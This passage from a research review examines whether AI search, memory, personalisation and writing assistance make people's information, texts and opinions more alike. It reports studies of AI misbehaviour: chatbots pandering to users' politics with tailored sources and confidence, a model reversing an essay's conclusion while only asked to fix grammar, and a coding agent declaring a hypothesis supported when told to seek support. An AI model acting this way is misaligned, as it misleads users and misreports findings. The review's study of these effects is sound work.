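The upward trend that Wright and colleagues found seems to conflict with *Artificial Hivemind*, which describes models as repetitive and alike. That study collected fifty responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, and compared whole responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

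Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. When Wright and colleagues applied cosine similarity to their own models' answers, most of the improvement over time disappeared, as did the effects of retrieval and model size, although GPT-5 still stood out. Two essays about democracy can contain different facts and still have similar embeddings because they share a subject, format and tone.

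*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* estimates how much similarity to expect from shared subject matter alone. It compares responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of the pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Shared subject matter therefore explains much of the similarity, but not all of it.

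The researchers also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. The effective number of comparisons was as high as 6.2 mostly because some responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, it was 1.9. An assistant that offers several options gives each reader more variety, even if every reader gets the same list.

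People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models might be copying human habits. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds a comparison with people. Across several languages, average similarity was 0.857 between responses from one model, 0.750 between responses from different models and 0.657 between people's responses to the same prompts. The models' responses were therefore more alike than people's, whether we use the figure for one model, which fits a world where everyone uses the same assistant, or the figure for different models, which fits one where people use many.

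Both trends could also be real. Wright and colleagues measured the variety within each model but did not test whether different models make the same claims. Each model could draw on a larger set of facts while those sets became more similar across models.

### Models released since GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest model in the comparison with search. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists several later generations, up to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. Studies of newer models have mostly measured similarity in other ways, with mixed results.

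*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared three years of models from different providers. On a test asking for original and unexpected uses of things, the average embedding distance between providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that agreement between models kept rising with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, while their agreement with human readers stopped rising at about the level of agreement between two readers. The researchers call the trend only suggestive, partly because newer models from a single company showed no such rise over a few months.

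*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 metrics and found that the answer depends on the metric. Embedding distance between models fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, which suggests convergence, but the models' vocabulary and the way they end their answers became much more distinct. Individual models also repeated themselves more, whereas Wright and colleagues found the opposite for claims. Both findings could be true if models presented a wider range of facts in an increasingly fixed format.

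GPT-5's effective number was five times GPT-4o's, and a further increase of only 19% would have matched the search baseline. Later models may therefore already make claims as varied as those from a web search.

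## Does AI search or personalisation narrow what people are shown?

Researchers have to record what appears on people's screens, because counting the claims a model can make doesn't show how many of them reach any one reader. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed such records for 37,561 readers of The Washington Post and found that AI answers gave them a wider range of topics and more topics in common. But most of that result depends on counting an answer as read once it appears on the screen. And in two experiments, people searched more narrowly when a chat window replaced the usual menu or list of results. Personalisation is a separate issue, because an assistant that remembers its users can give different people different answers to the same question.

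### AI answers at The Washington Post

Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, the newspaper tested AI answers on its own search page. The first time a reader used the search box, the newspaper assigned her browser to one of two groups. The 26,639 readers in the comparison group saw the usual ranked list of articles. The other 10,922 saw an AI answer above the list, with links to up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

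Lee and colleagues used a program to sort 370,654 archived articles into 58 topics, such as immigration or the Supreme Court. Each article a reader opened and each AI answer that appeared on their screen counted as one unit of consumption. An article could belong to several topics, so one that was 60% politics and 40% economics added 0.6 to politics and 0.4 to economics. The researchers then calculated the effective number of topics for each reader and each group. They also identified the 14 topics that had reached the most comparison readers, and called consumption of these "shared information".

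| Measure | List only | AI answer and list | AI answer group, opened articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Effective topics, all readers pooled | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Average reader's share on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
| Pooled share on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% | 38.2% |
| Shared information per reader | 0.676 | 1.144 | 0.685 |
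| Readers who got any item mainly on a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |

With answers included, both individual and aggregate diversity rose, and shared information rose by 69%. Readers had more in common even as their attention moved away from the most popular topics, because they consumed more of everything. Consumption of the other 44 topics nearly doubled, from 0.687 to 1.339 units per reader, so the shared topics fell from about 50% to 46% of the total even though readers consumed more of them.

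The AI answers also led readers to search 29% more often. Readers who got the answers opened an article from the ordinary list after 32% of searches, compared with 53% for readers who didn't, and opened an article cited in an answer after 14%. Overall, readers who got the answers opened slightly more articles per person.

### Does an answer on the screen count as reading?

The last column of the table leaves out the answers and counts only the articles that people opened. The effective number of topics per reader is then almost the same in both groups, with no statistically significant difference. The share of readers who got anything on a shared topic falls slightly, whereas it rises by half when the answers are counted. The articles opened by readers with AI answers were still a little more varied across the whole group and leaned towards less popular topics. Lee and colleagues could not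 find out why. These readers did not search for less popular topics, and the articles cited for a given query were about as popular as those in the ordinary list.

Counting the AI answers in some way is reasonable, since many people use AI search so that they don't have to open anything. But it means the two groups are measured differently. A person who searched, read ten headlines and left scored zero in the comparison group but one in the AI group, even if she scrolled past the answer. About 40% of the comparison readers had no measured consumption, against 11% of those who got AI answers.

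This difference inflates the overlap between readers. Lee and colleagues compared every pair of readers in a group on a scale from 0 (no topics in common) to 1 (the same mix of topics). The average rose from 0.026 to 0.068, but any pair that included someone with no measured consumption counted as 0. Without those pairs, the averages are roughly 0.070 and 0.086, so the increase shrinks from 166% to about 20%. Even the direction of the change is uncertain, because the researchers report that it reverses when each article is given a single topic instead of a mixture. There is good evidence that AI answers show more people something on a widely read topic, but little evidence that people who were already reading became more alike in what they read.

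The weight of an answer is another arbitrary choice. The average answer had fewer than 100 words and the average opened article about 1,200, yet each counted as one unit. Total consumption rose by 82% measured in units, but by 14% measured in words. If an answer counts as half an article, the rise in shared information drops from 69% to 35%. But people don't read every word of the articles they open. Readers spent about 0.15 seconds per word on article pages, or 400 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. On pages with an AI answer, they spent 0.86 seconds per word of the answer, although this includes time spent looking at the links. A word in an answer therefore probably got more attention than a word in an article, so counting words would give answers too little weight.

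Lee and colleagues also assigned each answer the average of the topics of the articles it cited. An answer about rent caps that cites one article on housing and another on city politics would cover two effective topics, even if its text barely mentions politics, while an article entirely about housing would cover one. An answer can therefore look more varied than an article just because it is an average of several. The researchers checked whether readers with AI answers scored higher only because they consumed more items. When two items were drawn at random for each reader, those with AI answers still scored higher, at 4.67 topics against 3.71. But this check can't remove the effect of averaging, because each answer's topics are still averaged from the articles it cites.

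The size of the effect varies widely with such choices. In the main analysis, AI answers added 0.97 effective topics per reader. The figure was 4.22 when the researchers estimated topics from the text of the answers instead of the cited articles, and 0.32 when they reran the topic program with a different random starting point, which produced 72 topics. All three figures are positive, so the direction looks fairly secure if answers count as consumption. Anyone who quotes the size should say which analysis it comes from.

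The experiment also has more ordinary weaknesses. The per-reader figures leave out anyone with fewer than two items, which excludes 70% of the comparison group but only 39% of the group given AI answers. The averages therefore describe somewhat different kinds of reader, despite the random assignment. The newspaper did not disclose exactly how it assigned people, and the proportion who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups differed slightly before anyone searched, though adjusting for this hardly changed the results. The researchers did not register their comparisons in advance. The experiment ran during a presidential election, but leaving out political topics made little difference.

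The biggest limitation for our purposes is that the score measures topics, not viewpoints, and better counting would not fix this. A reader who opens three articles against rent caps gets the same score as one who reads both sides, because all the articles are about housing. Lee and colleagues note that people who read about the same topics may not have seen the same facts or opinions. The researchers also had no data on what anyone understood or believed.

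### When chat replaces the list

The Post put its AI answers above a list that readers could still use. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, tested what happens when people no longer have the familiar tools. They asked 362 people from New York and New Jersey to choose an event from a catalogue of about 4,000 concerts, sports matches and shows. One in twenty received a prize, which could be a ticket to the event they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to choose carefully. One group used drop-down menus and a search box, another used an AI chat, and a third had both.

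| Average per person | Menus | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of event searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49% | 63% | 53% |
| Value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

People who had only the chat usually searched for a single type of event. Allu and Kagan suggest that an empty chat box leads people to ask for what they already have in mind, which the assistant then returns. One participant asked for "food related events", which the catalogue did not contain. A menu listing music, sports, and arts and theatre would have made that obvious. The researchers call this pattern an echo chamber, although the system had no information about its users and did not infer their tastes. Using either of two newer models instead of an older one made no difference.

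The comparison of 1.10 with 1.87 somewhat exaggerates the narrowing. Trying another type of event took one click in the menu but a new request in the chat, so the menu score may include idle clicks that taught people little. The chat group valued their events significantly less than the group with both tools, but not significantly less than the group with menus alone. The loss was mostly among people who started with no particular event in mind. They valued their choice almost $16 less with chat than with menus. People looking for a specific artist or team did about as well with chat, menus or both.

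The same thing can happen with political questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 people research universal health care, student debt or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants used either a conventional search engine or an AI chat, with or without references, and then wrote a short essay. For each topic, every system drew on the same 47 documents, 18 supporting the proposal, 20 opposing it and 9 neutral.

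People asked more one-sided questions in the chat than in the search engine, even though the documents were balanced. In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues made the chat express an opinion, and the questions became even more biased when that opinion matched the user's. The models are now several generations old, but better models would not necessarily remove the effect, because it began with what people typed. A diversity score for the collection of documents would have been the same in every condition, so detecting the difference would require scoring the questions or the answers each person received.

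These experiments conflict less with the Post's than they seem to. The Post's AI group resembles the participants who had both menus and chat, who did about as well as those with menus alone. An AI answer may broaden what people see when it is added to a list and narrow it when it replaces the list. The evidence is indirect, since one experiment counted news topics and another counted types of event. A direct test would give some news readers a list, some an AI answer and some both, then compare the range of viewpoints each group saw.

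### Which sources the answers use

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared results for 55,936 queries from six AI search engines with those from Google and Bing. The AI engines linked to an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of the traditional engines. Over all the queries, however, the AI engines spread their links slightly more evenly across websites, and 37% of all the websites in the study appeared only in AI results. Individual diversity was therefore lower with AI search while aggregate diversity was slightly higher, and the two have also moved in opposite directions for recommenders.

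In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries to several systems and found that the systems relied on quite different sources. They compared the 100 websites that each system cited most, measuring overlap as the number of websites on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap with ordinary Google results was 68% for Google's AI summaries but only 25% for GPT-4o-mini with web search. GPT-4o-mini took 27% of its citations from encyclopaedias and reference works, compared with about 10% for Google, and almost none from social media and forums, compared with 13% for Google. The "answer bubble" of the title is this difference between systems, so two people who ask the same system the same question could still get the same answer.

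The links in an AI summary are a poor guide to what people read, because few people follow them. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. People who read only the summary see only as much of each source as the summary includes. The researchers therefore split the summaries into single facts and used a language model to estimate how well each cited source supported them. Compared with the average source, Google's summaries reflected social media and forums 22 percentage points less and Wikipedia 5 points more. A summary that cites both a forum and Wikipedia may therefore draw mostly on Wikipedia.

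This matters for the Post experiment, where every cited article counted equally towards an answer's topics. Lee and colleagues found that giving more weight to the articles cited first barely changed the results, but an answer might also make little use of the first article it cites. Part of the 22-point gap could come from the scoring, because forum posts are often short. Huang and colleagues scored each source by its best-matching passage, and a long page has more passages that might match. When they used the average passage instead, most or all of the apparent bias against short sources disappeared.

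The answers also differed in how tentative they were. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers without web search, 1.5% of its answers with web search, and 1.0% of Google's summaries. A reader could see the same claims in each but be more confident in them after reading one than another. None of the standard diversity metrics would measure that difference.

### What an assistant remembers

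Many assistants now store facts and preferences from users' past conversations and add the ones that seem relevant to later prompts. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes answers less varied. They collected 1,000 preferences from real conversations with chatbots and, for each one, wrote a question about the same category in a different situation. For example, if a user preferred Python for one kind of programming job, the question would ask for a language for a different kind of job, where several choices were reasonable.

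Six models answered each question ten times, and another model grouped answers that were equivalent for the user's purposes. The history contained the conversation with the preference and up to fifty unrelated ones. The table shows the average number of different answers out of ten.

| Model | No history | Full history in the prompt | Five memory systems (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 3.67 | 3.54 | 2.16–2.81 |
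| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.56 | 3.50 | 2.21–2.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.58 | 2.87 | 2.09–3.04 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.30 | 2.47 | 1.79–2.13 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 3.05 | 3.55 | 2.14–2.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.82 | 3.15 | 1.67–2.54 |

On average, memory reduced entropy by 34.1% compared with no history and by 34.7% compared with the full history. With memory, all ten answers were equivalent for about a third of the questions, compared with about 6% without any history. For most models, the full history had little effect on variety, although it contained the same preference. This is probably because the preference was mixed in with unrelated conversations, whereas a memory system picks it out. Consistent with this, the reduction generally shrank as the researchers added more unrelated conversations.

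Simple remedies did not close the gap. Instructing the models to give diverse responses or raising the temperature above its normal setting had little effect. Rephrasing the question ten ways helped, but it also helped the models without memory. None of these remedies involved asking for something different after seeing the first answer, which worked well for Kirsten and colleagues' lists of famous people.

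Tan and colleagues measured output diversity, but a user would normally ask once and see one answer, so memory affects her by changing which answer she gets. Over a year of questions, the advice she sees could lean increasingly towards things she has already said she likes, but the researchers used fixed histories and did not follow anyone over time. They also chose questions that had many reasonable answers, so the percentages would not apply to everyday use. Some of the lost variety is good service. A programmer who knows Python may be glad to hear about Python again, and measuring entropy doesn't show whether a suggestion is helpful or narrow. The researchers acknowledge that people could disagree about when a stored preference should apply.

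### Answers that follow a user's politics

Tailoring is more troubling when it affects facts or sources. Chatbots have long tended to agree with their users. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) found that early chatbots agreed with users' opinions about three times as often as they disagreed. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok told people with different politics different things. The researchers had another language model play five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. The characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology, and the researchers repeated each set-up 100 times.

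The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, most strongly for the extreme characters. According to *AI Pandering*, they also recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. These last two findings matter most here because they concern information users did not already have.

The 60–90% figure probably overstates what happens when someone just asks a question. Bisbee and colleagues told the simulated users to debate the chatbot, try to convince it, and stop once they had succeeded or concluded they never would. Some real users argue like that, but many ask one question and leave.

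Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested personalisation that carries over between conversations. They gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, either through its memory or as standing instructions. They then asked eight questions on other topics in new conversations. When asked for ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested secure borders, traditional values and less regulation to the account with Republican instructions, and climate action, universal education and human rights to the one with Democratic instructions. Its choice of news stories showed no such pattern, and its answers on the effects of climate change were much the same.

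Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also calculated the overlap in vocabulary between each pair of accounts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two Republican versions had an average overlap of 0.23 with each other, and the Republican and Democratic memory accounts had 0.24. By that score, politics made no difference, although a difference is clear from reading the answers. Either the metric misses differences in substance, or some of the differences are due to chance. The study can't determine which, because the researchers asked most questions only once per account and so couldn't measure how much an answer changes when the same user asks again.

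They also found that ChatGPT argued against the Republican character's views on vaccines and diversity programmes for 10 and 20 messages, and stored those views only after a direct request to remember them.

Tailored answers could leave people less informed even if they know about the tailoring. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a mathematical model of an assistant that tries both to be accurate and to please its users. Users who expect it to try to please them can correct for the predictable bias, but they still learn less because the advice changes less when the facts change. Users who don't expect this mistake the assistant's agreement for evidence. Counting the claims in each answer would not reveal either problem.

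### How views can narrow while people grow apart

When everyone gets the same narrow answer, narrowing and homogenization occur together, but personalisation can cause narrowing without homogenization. Suppose an assistant chooses among four news sources, A to D, each time someone asks for a recommendation. The table gives the effective numbers for three ways it might choose. In the middle row, half the users get A and B 45% of the time each, and C and D 5% each. The other half get the reverse.

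| What users get | Individual | Aggregate | Between-person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets all four equally often | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Two equal camps, each with two favoured sources | 2.8 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Nine in ten users get only A, the rest only B | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the second row, each person sees less variety than before and the two camps see different things, but the four sources are still equally common overall. The Spotify podcast experiment found a similar difference between individual and aggregate diversity. In the third row, personalisation also reduces the variety across all users, because most of them already have the same preference.

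Tan and colleagues' results correspond to the first column, since they asked the same question repeatedly on behalf of one user. Bisbee and colleagues' results are relevant to the last column, because they compared users with different politics. Neither study shows which row best describes a real assistant. That depends on how preferences are distributed among its users, which can't be learned from five invented characters. To find out, a researcher would need to ask each question several times on behalf of each of many real users, to separate tailoring from chance.

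## Does writing with AI make people's texts and ideas more alike?

Most experiments find that AI help makes different people's texts somewhat more alike, but it is less clear whether their ideas converge or only their wording. An essay that someone writes with an assistant is better evidence of her beliefs than an answer the assistant shows her, because she has agreed to submit the essay. However, people can submit a text without agreeing with it.

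### The average effect

Much of this research follows an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), who randomly assigned story writers to three groups. The first worked alone, the second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the third for five. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that the stories written with AI help were rated more creative but were more similar to each other. Between-person diversity fell, although each writer may well have considered more plots than she would have alone.

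Padmakumar and He (2024) tested help with the wording itself by having people write argumentative essays with an AI that completed their text. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) notes that the effect was similar.

De Rooij and Biskjaer's later meta-analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. On average, AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.334). If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

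An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found that AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, more than twice that average. The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap. De Rooij and Biskjaer's preprint *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) reports a stronger effect when the task sets a specific problem than when it is very open. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transport as an example of a specific problem and listing creative uses for a paperclip as an example of an open task.

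A few of the studies gave people a new task after they had stopped using the AI, and their ideas were still more alike. This result is the most relevant to beliefs because it suggests that the writers had changed, as well as their texts. But it comes from only a small group of studies, and people can reuse an AI's idea without believing it. De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that AI can lead people to "think alike", which is a broader claim than their data on ideas, designs and texts support.

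### Does AI change the opinion in the text?

Argumentative essays are a better guide to belief than stories because the writer has to take a position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to have access to GPT-4o-mini and 45 to write alone.

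Of the 55 people with the assistant, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, and their essays resembled those written without AI. The other 27 relied on it heavily. A language model labelled the essays, and the share labelled neutral was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among these heavy users than in the group without AI. If 30% of the people without AI wrote neutral essays, for example, about 51% of the heavy users did, a difference of five or six essays among the 27.

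Random assignment does not prevent bias in this comparison, because the heavy users chose how much to use the AI. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness might be more willing to let the AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people with the other 45 would avoid this problem, though including the lighter users would dilute any effect.

Abdulhai and colleagues' second test used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after getting comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models. As measured by embeddings, the students' revisions changed the meaning a little and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in a common direction. From reading examples, the researchers describe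 that direction as support for self-driving cars. When asked to revise the grammar of an essay that concluded that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages, Claude Haiku wrote that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages.

The test behind that example exaggerates the danger of proofreading with AI, though the example should still worry anyone who does it. For what they call a minimal edit, the researchers told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so large changes are to be expected. Grammar edits changed much less, especially when the model did not see the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. Adding the comments raised the measured shift for GPT-5-mini from 0.013 to 0.042. Still, the test is the best evidence in the study that AI can change an expressed opinion, because students and models revised the same drafts. It omits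 only the writer's chance to reject the edit.

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a human and one that detection software classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives the difference as a full point.) The AI-generated reviews were also more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility, and less likely to comment on clarity. The quality of the papers cannot explain these differences, because both kinds of review covered the same papers. But reviewers who break the conference's ban on AI-generated reviews may differ from those who don't, and the study cannot show whether the reviewers who broke it agreed with the scores they submitted.

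### Similar code, different solutions

The main objection to the research on homogenization is that wording can become more alike while ideas stay as varied as before. Burtch tested this with 61,565 public entries to 285 Kaggle contests from 2019 to mid-2026.

The clearest convergence was in the random seed, an arbitrary number that programmers set so that others can reproduce their results. Most programmers consider the choice of seed unimportant, but many already used 42 because of Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. 42's share rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and about 1.2 points a month afterwards. By May 2026, 92% of the entries that set a seed used 42.

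To separate wording from approach, Burtch compared the entries in each contest in two ways. One measure counts the words and symbols in the code, singly and in adjacent pairs, and gives more weight to the rarer ones. The other uses embeddings from a model trained to find code that does a similar job. Burtch checked both measures on 25 artificial programs, which paired each of five machine-learning methods with each of five ways of naming variables. The table shows the average distance between two programs.

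| Pair of programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The wording measure responds mostly to the names, and the approach measure responds mostly to the method, so one can change without the other. In the real contests, distance in wording fell by about one standard deviation after ChatGPT's release. Distance in approach fell by 0.43 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is wide enough that approaches could have converged about as quickly as wording, so this result alone is weak evidence that approaches converged more slowly.

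A second calculation gives a firmer answer. It counts the independent ways in which entries differ, a kind of effective number. This count fell by 0.16 a month for wording, relative to the earlier trend. It rose by 0.04 a month for approach, and the margin of error rules out all but a very small fall.

One result suggests convergence in approach. When the share of entries with AI-written comments was ten percentage points higher, the average distance between entries was 0.017 lower in wording and 0.009 lower in approach. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effective number for approach did not change significantly.

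Burtch's explanation is that people make some choices themselves and delegate others to the assistant. Variable names and routines for loading data became more alike, but the choice of learning algorithm did not, probably because programmers tell the assistant which algorithm they want and leave the rest to it. Kaggle also rewards people for finding a better solution than everyone else.

This explanation is less reassuring for essays, because people can delegate the opinion as well as the prose. Someone who asks an assistant for "an essay about rent caps" without saying which side to argue has delegated both, as some of the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial may have done. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most experiments leave the person responsible for the text, with AI only as a helper. They may therefore understate what happens when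 people delegate more. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024) studied the extreme case, in which GPT-4 wrote the essays with no human writer, and found that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection.

### Could a study separate wording from ideas in essays?

Burtch thinks the separation is harder to make in prose, where similar wording can express opposite points. But researchers could copy the validation step by writing 25 essays on rent caps that pair each of five positions with each of five styles, then looking for a measure that groups the essays by position regardless of style. Ordinary embeddings would probably fail because they mix style, topic and stance.

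*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed short essays by 247 people, who wrote with no AI, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. The assistants gave short comments instead of writing the essays. When people had both, each assistant had its own role. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other looked at logic and evidence. To remove some of the wording, the researchers had a language model reduce each essay to three to five key points.

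| Help with writing | Average similarity of key points |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

One assistant increased similarity by a statistically significant but very small amount, and with two assistants similarity was almost the same as without AI. The difference between one and two assistants narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.065), so this does not establish that two are better. The two-assistant group also got a mixture of models and specialised roles, so the number of assistants may not be what mattered. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, which extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment, used ten AI personas to generate 300 story plots. It supports the idea that varied help matters.

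The closest result to Burtch's for prose comes from *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 1,053 first-year students had 45 minutes to advise a university on promoting its merchandise shop. ChatGPT raised their average score from about 2.1 to 3.0 out of 5. It also increased the number of ideas in each answer and brought the answers closer to experts' recommendations, but left the diversity of ideas largely unchanged. These findings are compatible because answers can become more like the experts' recommendations without becoming more like each other.

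The diversity measure was at least sensitive enough to detect that a short training in causal reasoning made students' ideas more varied, whether or not they had ChatGPT. However, the researchers randomised 13 whole classes instead of individual students, which makes small effects harder to detect. Several of the researchers also worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

AI may also allow varied research methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human ones. But the agents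 worked alone, so the study measured output diversity. Researchers using the same agent might still all accept the first analysis it proposed.

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, although the estimates hardly changed. Two reports could therefore have nearly the same methods and numbers but opposite conclusions, and a measure of their overall similarity could easily miss the difference.

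### What the writer thinks

Even a perfect measure of the opinions in people's essays would not show what the writers believe, because people accept wording they would not have chosen themselves. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. They were also doing a paid online task, so they had little reason to insist on their own wording.

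Sourati and colleagues describe research in which AI polishing made it harder to predict writers' politics from their texts. The polishing presumably did not change anyone's politics, so the texts had become worse evidence of them. People's beliefs could also become more alike without their texts showing it, since two people might use different words and examples to defend a position that both got from the same assistant. Even if only the texts converge, their readers' exposure diversity may fall.

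Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-generated essays failed to convey users' actual opinions. They may be right, but they never measured those opinions. One open question invited people to comment on how well the essay reflected their views, but no question asked whether they thought money leads to happiness. At least three histories could therefore lie behind a neutral essay:

| Writer's view before | Essay | Writer's view after | What happened |
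|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | The essay matches a view she already had |
| Money leads to happiness | Neutral | Money leads to happiness | The essay misrepresents her |
| Money leads to happiness | Neutral | Neutral | Her belief changed |

Researchers could tell these apart with a short survey. Everyone, including the people who write alone, would privately answer the essay question on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after writing. Some co-writing experiments have measured attitudes afterwards. Answering beforehand might make people stick to their first view, so the researchers could ask a random half only afterwards and compare the two halves' final answers.

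To detect homogenization, researchers would need to compare the spread of private answers between the two groups, as well as the average. If the AI group's essays were more alike but its private answers were as spread out as the other group's, the AI would have changed what people expressed without making their beliefs more alike. If the private answers were also less spread out, beliefs would have converged, at least for the moment.

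The extra question would take almost no effort to add, but detecting a change in spread requires many people. With groups of 55 and 45, and answers that roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation would have to be about a quarter smaller in the AI group for the difference to be statistically significant. A study would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction.

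## Do people's opinions converge after using AI assistants?

Nobody has shown that ordinary use of AI assistants makes people's opinions more alike. Assistants can change opinions, but most experiments report only the average change, which doesn't show whether people's opinions moved closer together. Two large experiments measured how far apart people were, with different results. In one, people's views on policy became slightly more spread out after they talked to an assistant. In the other, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up making more similar decisions.

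### Shift, convergence and reinforcement

Suppose three people rate their support for rent caps at 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each then discusses the subject with an assistant. Here are three simple rules for how a view *x* might change:

shift: new view = *x* + *s*

convergence: new view = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*

reinforcement: new view = *x* + *r*(*x* − 50)

Under the shift rule, everyone moves by the same amount, *s*. Under the convergence rule, everyone moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the same position, *m*, so people who start further from *m* move more. Under the reinforcement rule, people move further from the middle of the scale. The table uses *s* = 10, *w* = 0.1, *m* = 70 and *r* = 0.1, and gives spread as the standard deviation.

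| Rule | Views | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 20, 50, 80 | 50 | 24.5 |
| Shift | 30, 60, 90 | 60 | 24.5 |
| Convergence | 25, 52, 79 | 52 | 22.0 |
| Reinforcement | 17, 50, 83 | 50 | 26.9 |

The shift moves the average most but doesn't change the spread. Convergence multiplies the distance between any two people by 1 − *w*, so when *w* is 0.1, the standard deviation falls by 10%. The variance, its square, falls by 19%, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The same effect looks nearly twice as large in a paper that reports variance instead of standard deviation.

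The fall in spread doesn't depend on *m*. If *m* were 50, people would converge without the average moving at all.

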